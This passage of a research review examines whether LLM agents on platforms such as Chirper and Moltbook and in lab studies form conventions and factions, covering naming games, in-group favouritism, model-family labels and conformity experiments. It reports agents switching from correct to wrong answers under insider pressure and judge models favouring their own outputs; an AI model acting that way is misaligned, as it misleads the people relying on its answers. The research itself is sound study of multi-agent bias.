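Chirper changed models around July 2023, during weeks 9–14 of the gender data, and the preference for similar accounts disappeared in the same weeks. Fadaei and colleagues link its decline to the growing density of the network, but the new models may simply have chosen accounts differently. The instrument also became very weak in weeks 9–16, as one might expect if a new model had disrupted the agents' usual language.

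The July change alone cannot explain the apparent influence in weeks 33–48 (11 December 2023 to 31 March 2024), but there must have been a later change. Coppolillo and colleagues report that Nous-Capybara produced 48% of Chirper's content and GPT-3.5 Turbo 34.7%, and they list no Claude model. The Capybara version they name has 34 billion parameters, and its developer did not release a model of that size until November 2023. If their data cover the same year, as the nearly identical number of agents suggests, Chirper moved a large part of its traffic to Capybara shortly before or during weeks 33–48.

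Suppose that such a switch in week 36 raises the scores of agents A and B by 10 points, and that B follows A. A posts every week, so its score rises in week 36. B posts in weeks 35 and 37 but not in week 36. The researchers fill the gap with B's score from week 35, so B's rise appears a week after A's. In the regression, this would count as B moving toward A, although both changed at the same time. If the accounts A follows also switched in week 36, the instrumental variable would support the same mistaken conclusion.

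The week effect would remove this switch only if the switch reached every agent. The agent fixed effect would not remove it, because that effect covers only what stays constant during an eight-week window, such as the steady effect of a persona prompt or of a model the agent used throughout. The tie model has no agent fixed effects, so even constant differences in persona or model can look like a preference for similar accounts.

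Creators are another possible hidden cause. About 30,000 people created the 75,000 agents, or 2.5 each on average. One person might create several characters for a story, and those characters might follow one another and change their tone as the plot develops. A fixed effect for each character would control for its usual tone but not for changes that come from the plot. Fadaei and colleagues had the creators' usernames, so they could have excluded ties between agents with the same creator and checked whether the results held.

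The platform's records may also allow a better test of the models' role. Chirper apparently recorded which model wrote what, since Coppolillo and colleagues could calculate each model's share of the content. Researchers could compare each agent only with others using the same model in the same week, leaving out weeks when an agent changed models or did not post. To separate selection from influence, Chirper could also randomise which accounts its software offers each agent to follow.

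## Groups that form among copies of one model

On Moltbook and Chirper, a hidden difference in model, persona or owner could explain almost any cluster. Researchers can remove those differences in a laboratory by giving every agent the same underlying model and no persona prompt. Any groups that still form must come from chance, from contact between the agents or from the set-up.

### The naming game

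In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of one model play a naming game. A program picks two agents at random and shows each the same ten letters in shuffled order, along with a record of that agent's last five interactions, including both players' letters and the points it earned. The two agents choose a letter at the same time. If their letters match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. The program then updates both records and picks another pair. The prompt describes a two-player game and doesn't mention a wider population, so agents have a reason to match their current partner but none to seek general agreement.

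Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. With every model, the population still ended up using a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 population did so by round 15. Populations of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed on a letter, as did populations that could choose from the whole alphabet.

A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this happens. With no record to go on, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. After a match, it repeated the successful letter 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. Switching alone cannot produce agreement, because if an agent playing Q meets one playing M and both switch, they still mismatch. The bias toward M appeared once agents had longer records. An agent that had played M against Q and then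 Q against M chose M 84.8% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Such asymmetries made M slightly more common and therefore more likely to succeed, and all 40 populations settled on it.

The population can therefore have a preference that its members lack at the start. Ashery and colleagues report this for all four models, but the evidence for Claude is weaker. Claude's first choices split almost evenly, 5,016 to 4,984, and 26 of its 40 populations settled on the same letter. Forty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

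Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg object that such results could reflect material about coordination games in the models' training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that the real question is how pairs that have agreed on different words come to agree with everyone else. Ashery and colleagues also got a biased consensus when they replaced the letters with random strings. The models may well have learned from their training data to repeat a successful choice, but that habit could still lead separate groups to different conventions.

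### How two identical groups can end up different

Eight identical agents might be split into two groups of four that never meet. Each agent plays the letter its partners played most often in the meetings it remembers, and picks at random if there is a tie or it remembers nothing. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found that this rule, known as fictitious play, describes the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash well. The meetings in the first group, A to D, might go as follows.

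| Meeting | Letters played | Partners' letters that each then remembers |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Q and Q, by chance | A: Q; B: Q |
| C and D | Q and M, by chance | C: M; D: Q |
| A and D | Q and Q | A: Q, Q; D: Q, Q |
| A and C | Q and M | A: Q, Q, M; C: M, Q |
| C and D | either letter and Q | C: M, Q, Q; D: Q, Q and C's letter |

All four agents now remember more Qs than Ms, so they play Q from then on. If the other group has the same sequence of meetings but every random choice comes out the other way, it settles on M. Averaging alone could not have separated agents that started out identical. If an agent with five Qs in its memory moved to the other group, it would switch to M only after three failed matches.

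The 40 populations per model give an idea of how often separated groups would differ. If a share p of populations settles on one letter and the rest on the other, two isolated populations end up with different letters with probability

2p(1 − p)

The chance that two isolated populations settle on different conventions depends on the model. It is about 46% for Claude, where 26 of 40 populations chose the same letter, and 18% for Llama 2, where 36 of 40 did. It is close to zero for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, because all 40 populations of each model chose the same letter.

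### Group size and who meets whom

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied how the outcome changes as the population grows. Querying a model for every choice would have been too slow, so they recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible sequence of up to five interactions. They then used those probabilities to simulate agents.

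A few early matches could decide the outcome in small populations, but in large ones luck averaged out and the model's own tendencies decided it. With GPT-4o and the word pair "White" and "African", for example, the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as the population grew. By the formula above, the chance that two isolated populations would settle on different words falls from 47% to 40%, 4% and zero. The size at which chance stopped mattering ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Beyond that size, copies of one model would reach the same convention even in groups that never meet.

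Populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on the convention "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", even though individual agents on all four models had nearly the same initial tendency.

Group size may have a different effect on opinions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports tests of three other models in groups of 20 to 500. As groups got larger, the majority's influence stayed level or grew slightly, while the models' own bias tended to shrink. Even a large group might therefore keep whichever opinion was most common at the start.

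All these groups were either isolated or fully mixed, while agents on a forum mostly meet a limited circle. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight fixed networks, where each agent could meet only three others, and let them choose among ten letters. Across 432 simulations, networks with tight local neighbourhoods kept more competing conventions than networks that mixed the agents well. When the agents had a longer memory, these clustered networks settled into their divided state faster. This is direct evidence that copies of one model can stay divided without being completely isolated from each other.

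The division may not last in larger populations. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the recorded probabilities to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Agreement took up to twelve times as long when agents were limited to four partners. But for 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, every run still ended in agreement, and in 40 of those the same word won most runs on every type of network. These networks connected agents at random, so they had few tightly connected groups, and agents had only two words to choose from. The simulations could also run far longer than the roughly 200 interactions per agent after which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert stopped, and some of the divisions they found might have disappeared with more time.

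### How many agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a committed minority, a few agents that always play the other letter, can change an established convention. The number required varied widely between models. With Llama 3, one committed agent among 48 (2%) could overturn the less favoured letter, while overturning the favoured letter took six. With Claude, it took five of 24 to overturn either letter. With Llama 2, overturning the favoured letter took 16 of 24 (67%), a majority of the population. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

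A committed group below the threshold keeps using its own word, so the population stays mixed. On a forum, a persona prompt that holds some agents to a habit could create a similar lasting cluster, even if every agent ran on the same model.

The threshold also depends on the committed agents' positions in the network. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, Passaro and colleagues found typical thresholds of 3% if the committed agents held those central positions, 16% if their positions were random and 35% if they were the least connected. A few busy accounts could therefore change a forum's custom more easily than its total membership suggests, if other agents respond to them.

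### Ten agents without a character

In the naming game, agents can differ only in the word they choose. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) gave agents more freedom. It placed ten copies of a small Llama 2 model on a 50-by-50 grid. The agents started with no personality or memories, and there were no points to earn. At each of 100 steps, an agent could send a message to agents within five squares, rewrite its summary of events and move.

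In a simulation by Takata and colleagues, agents that came close to one another began to share things they had made up. The grid was empty, but one cluster of agents talked about a cave and a hill, and another about treasure and trees. One agent introduced the hashtags "#cooperation" and "#competition", a neighbour adopted them, and a third agent picked them up when it joined the cluster. The hashtags lasted until step 34. These are small local customs, but the researchers did not test whether agents treated outsiders differently.

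Takata and colleagues also gave the agents the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 personality types. Nine of the ten agents had the same type at the start, and after 100 steps the ten had five types between them. They attribute the change to social interaction. However, the agents' initial scores were near the midpoint on three of the four scales, so a slight shift could change the type. The agents also developed different types, though fewer, when they could not exchange messages. Random word choice and each agent's own summaries evidently produced some of the variety.

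The experiment that varied message range, with ten runs for each range, is more informative. Few new hashtags appeared when every message reached every agent, and the longest-lasting hashtags appeared at short ranges. Local contact helped local customs survive, as it did in the naming game.

### Favouritism that agents learn by observation

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents treat members of their own group better. The design comes from the psychologist Henri Tajfel, whose experiments around 1970 found that people favour their own group even when the division is arbitrary. Chen ran about 4,400 small societies of agents on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

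A standard society has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. The software logs what each agent gave and received, with everyone's group name. Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions under conditions that differ in one respect, such as whether it sees the log or the labels. If F is the number of points for the insider minus the number for the outsider, then

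label effect = F(labels, no log) − F(no labels, no log)

history effect = F(labels, log) − F(labels, no log)

Earlier studies of this kind required agents to give away all the points. Under that rule, the label effect on GPT-4.1 mini was 6.2 points and the history effect was 0.4. When agents could keep points for themselves, the label effect fell to 1.8 and the history effect rose to 3.8. The label effect shrank on all twelve models where it had exceeded 3 points, and the history effect reached about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The history effect also extended to strangers who had a group label but had never played.

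Agents that saw a log also gave away more points, so some of the history effect may be greater generosity. An agent that gives three points and splits them 2.5 to 0.5 has a favouritism score of 2. If it gives nine and splits them 7.5 to 1.5, the score is 6, although the insider's share is the same.

Chen replaced the log with invented histories, and generosity cannot explain the results. In the first history, each group favoured itself. In the second, the agent's own group favoured the other group. The third was like the first, except that the particular insider had been stingy to the agent and the particular outsider had been generous. The last three columns show favouritism after these histories, with labels hidden and the option to keep points.

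| Model | Label effect, giving is free | Label effect, giving costs | History effect, giving costs | Groups favoured themselves | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
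| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All 18 models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. When everyone in the history had split the points evenly, favouritism was 1.6 or less for every model. Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed and have no fixed loyalty to their group.

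Reciprocity could also explain why agents favour insiders, since insiders in a self-favouring group have usually been generous to the agent itself. But most models still favoured insiders strongly when the history contained only the agent's own past gifts. GPT-6 Astra was an exception, favouring insiders by 0.2 points when the history contained only its own gifts and by 5.0 points when it contained only everyone else's.

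An individual's record could outweigh its group membership. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy insider, while agents on the four smallest models still favoured the insider. Agents also recognised individuals when the group labels were hidden. When Chen hid the labels and also renamed the two candidates, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Agents that seem to keep a group bias after the labels disappear may therefore be remembering particular individuals.

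These results also explain how slight favouritism can grow. A label makes agents favour insiders slightly, the log records it, and agents copy the record in later decisions. The newest models in the study, Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, split the points evenly in live play, so their logs contained no favouritism to copy. Astra and Sonnet took sides once they saw an invented history of favouritism. Opus barely did, although it copied generosity toward outsiders.

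Groups were fairly stable once they formed. Eight of the 15 OpenAI models never accepted a free offer to join another group, even when their own was poorer, and six accepted at most 10% of the time. An invitation from the richest other group had more effect. GPT-4o accepted 93% of such invitations, but six other models accepted 3% or fewer. Agents were much more likely to leave when their own group mistreated them. After two members targeted an agent for five rounds while the rest went along with it, 92–100% of agents on 14 models gave up three of their ten points to leave. A public reprimand of the offenders by the rest of the group usually restored the victim's attachment better than an apology or the return of the points.

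Chen's groups are the clearest factions so far among copies of one model. But Chen assigned the labels and the software kept the record, so the agents did not form the groups unaided. The history effect disappeared on GPT-4.1 mini when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, though it persisted on nine stronger models with every wording. Most results come from four to eight societies per condition.

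### What open forums lack

The naming game rewards agreement on every turn, whereas matching another agent's vocabulary on Moltbook earns at most an upvote. The laboratory agents also receive a record of past partners or events before each decision. Moltbook's agents may keep no such record and rarely interact with the same agent repeatedly, though Chirper's notes on past encounters are closer to the laboratory record.

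A reward may be the least important of these conditions. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let 50 agents running on one Qwen model communicate freely through a public feed, private messages and group chats. The agents had different personas, wrote their own memories and had no assigned goal. In each of ten runs of the same world, agents first contacted many others and then concentrated on a few. In a typical hour, more than half of the pairs that were talking stopped, but about 81% of the pairs that had talked for at least seven hours in a row continued.

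Some pairs formed in several runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain. Since each run began without shared memories, something about the personas must have made those pairs more likely. Pairs were more likely to last if both agents expressed similar and unusually strong emotions or traits at first contact, but similar personalities did not explain why the same pairs re-formed. With other models or sets of personas, pairs did not re-form more often than sociability would predict.

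Alisch and colleagues then swapped persona prompts or memories between agents. Either swap moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way toward the donor's. These effects add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap, probably because an agent's memories reflect the persona it had when it wrote them. Still, on a platform where agents keep and use their memories, interaction history could matter about as much as the persona prompt. The experiment did not test whether agents treated outsiders worse, so these lasting pairs and the communities around them cannot yet be called factions.

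In one respect, a forum might encourage favouritism more than the decisions in which Chen's agents had to give something up. Agents lose nothing by upvoting, and bare labels had their largest effect when agents lost nothing by giving. However, Chen's agents had to divide a fixed number of points, while forum agents can upvote insiders and outsiders alike. Labels would influence votes only if agents noticed them and became selective, and Moltbook's instruction to upvote generously discourages selectivity.

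## Model family as a dividing line

Chen's agents favoured their own group even when the groups had arbitrary labels such as Blue and Gold. Where owners choose the model, model families could serve as such groups, with Claude agents, for example, siding with other Claude agents. For that to happen, agents must respond to some sign that another agent shares their family, such as the family's name in a profile or post, or the style of the agent's text. A platform can hide names fairly easily but can hardly hide style.

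### Mixed groups with and without family names

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of names in groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents. The agents came from three, four or five families of open-weight models (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM).

In a game called Leader Election, every agent votes for a leader in each round and sends its vote, with a short message, to two agents of its choice. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, the agents vote on whom to remove. Removal requires about two thirds of the votes, and the group wins if it shrinks to the size of its smallest model family before time runs out. In a third task, the group elects a leader whose answer to a graduate-level multiple-choice question counts for everyone.

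The researchers varied only what the agents were told about one another. In unlabelled runs, agents appeared as numbers. In labelled runs, each agent's instructions named its family (for example, "a Gpt agent"), and the list of other agents included their families. In other runs, they shuffled the family names so that every agent had a false one, or replaced them with colours such as teal and maroon. They ran each version of the two games 50 times.

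To look for factions, they calculated how often agents adopted one another's votes. The weight of the tie from agent i to agent j is

w(i → j) = (rounds after which j voted as i had) / (rounds in which i wrote to j)

The first test compared the average weight within labels with the average between labels. Pairs without messages counted as zero, so the comparison reflects whom agents wrote to as well as whose votes they adopted. The second test used an algorithm to divide each network into communities, then used a score called adjusted mutual information (AMI) to measure how well these matched the labels. AMI is about 0 if communities and labels are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. A group counted as factional only if both tests showed division along the labels. The table gives the range of AMI over all group sizes and compositions.

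| Labels shown | Communities compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | true family | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 | 0.00–0.05 |
| True family names | true family | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Shuffled family names | name shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Shuffled family names | true family | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 | 0.07–0.17 |
| Shuffled colours | colour shown | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 | not tested |

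In the two games, all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names met the criterion for factions, and none of the 12 without labels did. A hidden trait of the agents could explain a cluster on Moltbook or Chirper, but it cannot explain the split in these games, because the researchers assigned the shuffled names.

The shuffled runs also separate the effect of the name from that of the model. Communities matched the false names much better than the true families. In the two games, the true families met the criterion only in groups of nine with families of four, three and two, where some overlap between false names and true families is unavoidable. The largest family's four name tags must go to the five agents outside that family. Only one of those five gets another name, so one of the two smaller families ends up entirely under the same false name.

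A shared model may still have some effect when it coincides with a shared name. In Leader Election groups with three agents per family, AMI was 0.53 with true names and 0.35 with shuffled ones, perhaps because agents that share both a model and a label tend to make the same choices. But colours showed the opposite pattern in Exclusion groups of the same composition, where AMI was 0.82 when each colour stood for one family and 0.95 when the colours cut across families.

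The agents often failed to name their own model family. Without a label, they named it correctly in 35% of answers. (This counts Gemma's answer "Gemini" as wrong, although Google makes both.) After reading a false label, they repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%. An agent that doesn't know its family can hardly favour it by name.

The prompts are not entirely neutral, although Del Giudice and colleagues stress that nothing in the tasks rewards agents for siding with their family. In the election, the winner will speak to humans for the group and relay the humans' orders, so agents might care who it is. In Exclusion, a removed agent stops participating, and nothing in the prompt indicates whether it still shares in a win. Agents could read both games as contests in which they need allies. One agent described its election as a race between a "Qwen-led coalition"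 and "a unified GPT front". Groups also split in the question task, where the leader only gives the answer, though less than in Exclusion. All three tasks require agents to choose among near-identical candidates, and a label is one of the few things that distinguish them.

The split made groups worse at their task. With true names, the average success rate in the two games fell from 96% to 81%. These averages leave out the largest Exclusion groups, which almost never succeeded anyway. The groups also generated 55% more tokens. How strongly groups split depended on which models they contained. Without Gemma, labelled Leader Election groups of nine still split, but only about half as strongly.

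### Wrong answers from insiders and outsiders

A family name can also affect a single decision, as Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani found in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). They tested 12 open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on nine multiple-choice tasks, ranging from comparing line lengths to factual knowledge and logical deduction. A model first answered each question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again after answers the researchers had written for seven supposed participants, who all chose the same wrong option. The researchers measured conformity, meaning how often the model switched to that option.

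When participants were unlabelled, the models conformed in 13.3% of cases, or 6.7% when they had to reason step by step before answering. The table shows the rates for labelled participants. Gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Label | Own group wrong | Other group wrong | Gap | Own group wrong, with reasoning | Other group wrong, with reasoning | Gap, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
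| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 | 8.1% | 4.7% | 3.3 |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 | 8.1% | 7.4% | 0.8 |
| Blue or green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 | 8.0% | 4.8% | 3.2 |

A majority from another family was less than half as persuasive as one from the model's own family. Most of this difference came from models discounting outsiders. Labelling a majority as same-family raised its persuasiveness above the unlabelled 13.3%, but the increase was statistically significant only when Soffer and colleagues excluded one small Llama model with unusually high conformity.

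Colours had at least as large an effect as family names, although the uncertainty ranges overlap (8.5 to 16.0 points for colours and 6.8 to 12.1 for families). The AI-or-human label had a smaller effect because the models hardly discounted human majorities. Developers may have trained them to give weight to human input, or the models may already treat unlabelled participants as human.

In the family test, the outsiders were always GPT models, so a low opinion of GPT would look the same as favouritism toward one's own family. Reputation can have a large effect. In another experiment, some participants had a safety credential, and the models were told nothing about their own standing. Conformity was 19.6% with credentialed majorities and 6.2% with uncredentialed ones, a larger gap than the one between families. The colour test shows that labels can divide models without any reputation, but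 reputation could still explain part of the family gap.

Soffer and colleagues also had one of the seven participants give the correct answer. In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments with people, such an ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, the effect depended on the ally's label. When six participants from the model's own family were wrong and a GPT participant was right, conformity rose from 16.4% to 21.6%. When six GPT participants were wrong and one from the model's own family was right, it fell from 6.9% to 3.2%. An ally from the same group as the majority made no clear difference. A single participant with a different label may make the boundary between groups more noticeable, so the model follows its own side more closely in both cases. In a mixed thread, a correction by an agent from another family could therefore increase conformity to the wrong answer.

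In the family test, step-by-step reasoning stopped an outsider's correction from backfiring. Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning suppresses most identity effects, and the family effects are no longer significant when each is compared with the unlabelled baseline. Reasoning removed about two thirds of the gap between same-family and other-family majorities, but the remaining difference, 8.1% against 4.7%, is still significant when the two are compared directly.

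### Personas as group labels

*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with personas. Each agent had a one-sentence persona, such as a software engineer who values evidence, and its peers' personas ranged from unrelated to almost the same. In the version closest to the family test, the agent read a single peer's persona and wrong answer. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B all adopted the wrong answer more often when the peer's persona was similar to their own. Over six sets of questions, the difference ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points and averaged 5.

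The family gap of 9.5 points is about twice that average, but the comparison is loose. The family test used different models, and each faced seven peers instead of one. Lei and colleagues also counted peers that were only "somewhat similar" as insiders, whereas two models either share a family or don't.

The effect of personas also depends heavily on the contrast between them. In another version, two peers gave different wrong answers. On one set of difficult questions, GPT-4o favoured the more similar peer by 4 points when the two differed only slightly in similarity, and by 21 points when one peer's persona was almost the same as its own and the other's was unrelated. Few pairs of agents on a forum would have personas that close. To find out whether persona or model family has the stronger effect, researchers would have to show both for each peer and vary them independently.

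When Lei and colleagues hid the peers' personas, the preference for the similar peer nearly vanished. So the persona effect, like the effect of family names, depends on agents seeing a label. Telling agents to ignore similarity and judge only the facts also reduced the preference substantially.

### Recognising a family by its style

In the tests with scripted peers, each peer gave only a letter or a stock sentence, so style played no part. On a forum, most of what agents see of one another is text. Roytburg and Ippolito's classifiers could usually identify the model behind a single post, but it is less certain that agents respond to the differences between models' posts.

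Del Giudice and colleagues looked for this information in the models' own probabilities. They calculated how probable each agent's model found the messages of the others. Messages from the same family were more probable by up to 0.07 nats per character. (A nat is a unit of natural logarithm.) They call the difference small, but it adds up. Over a message of 200 characters, 0.07 nats per character comes to 14 nats, and

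e^14 ≈ 1,200,000

so a typical same-family message would be about a million times as probable as a typical message of that length from another family. The subject of a message affects its probability too, so a model could not identify every author this way. Still, a clue to the family was there, and agents in unlabelled groups did not form communities around it.

In one unlabelled version of Leader Election with twelve agents, ties within model families were 16% stronger than ties between them. This slight difference disappeared when all the models used the same settings for randomness in word choice, so it is weak evidence that the agents responded to style.

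The games are a poor test of whether agents prefer their own family's writing, because agents chose whom to vote for and had no reason to judge the text. Models that judge the quality of answers do tend to favour their own answers, and Del Giudice and colleagues cite two explanations. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng linked the preference to models' ability to recognise their own text. In 2025, Koki Wataoka and colleagues argued that models may simply prefer text they find predictable. Soffer and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey that models learn to distinguish their own text from other models' in training after the base-model stage.

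These explanations lead to different expectations for a forum. If agents recognise their own model's text, they might favour only copies of that model, and could treat even an older version from the same developer as an outsider. If they prefer predictable text, they would also favour models from other families that write similarly. Models from different developers often give similar answers, so this preference would blur the boundary between families.

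An agent's style is also less stable than its name. A detailed persona prompt can change the style, and Ko and Geiping found that models partly adopt one another's manner in mixed conversations. An agent's family may therefore be easier to recognise in its first post than at the end of a long mixed thread.

### From short tasks to open networks

On Moltbook, an agent probably learns another agent's model family only if an account name, profile or post mentions it. Even then, agents from different families can be friendly to each other, as the Sonnet and GPT agents were in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

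Agents on a forum also have less need to take sides. In the label experiments, as in Chen's societies, agents had to make choices that excluded someone, such as casting a single vote or choosing two contacts per round. They also saw a label next to every peer.

The scripted tests mostly used questions with right answers and lasted a single round. Favouritism probably does not depend on right answers, because Lei and colleagues found that an argument from a similar peer also shifted GPT-4o's judgments more than one from a less similar peer when questions had no definite answer. A bigger gap in the evidence is that none of the three studies tested whether agents still favoured insiders after the task ended or the labels disappeared. The groups in the two games treated insiders differently for up to 20 or 30 rounds, but always on the same task.

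The effect may also be weaker in newer models. The label studies used mainly small or older models, and Del Giudice and colleagues did not test closed models such as Claude. Bare labels had almost no effect on the newest models in Chen's societies, and the same might be true of a family name alone.

If almost any visible label can divide agents, agents on a forum are more likely to split by labels such as a described character or a lobster emoji than by an underlying model that nobody mentions.

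### Observations that would show a family-based faction

Even if Moltbook's archive recorded each agent's model, a cluster of Claude agents would not be enough, because their owners may simply have given them similar tasks. Researchers would have to compare how agents from each family respond to posts from both. Let r(A, B) be the share of posts written by family B that agents from family A answer. A measure of favouritism is then

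F = [r(A, A) − r(A, B)] + [r(B, B) − r(B, A)]

Suppose that Claude agents answer 12% of Claude's posts and 8% of GPT's posts. If GPT agents do the same, F = (12 − 8) + (8 − 12) = 0, and both groups reply more often to Claude's posts. If GPT agents instead answer 12% of GPT's posts and 8% of Claude's, F is 8 percentage points.

Researchers could test the effect of names by showing the same post under different model family names. They could test the effect of style by removing the names and having each model rewrite the same posts, which would keep the subjects equal. Both tests would require assigning personas at random. A group would count as a faction only if F stayed positive over weeks and across subjects.

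Researchers could also change the model behind an established account while keeping its name, persona and memory files. If agents of the old family began to ignore the account and those of the new family began to answer it, they would be responding to the way the new model writes. If nothing changed, any favouritism toward the account would more likely depend on its name, its persona or what other agents had recorded about it.
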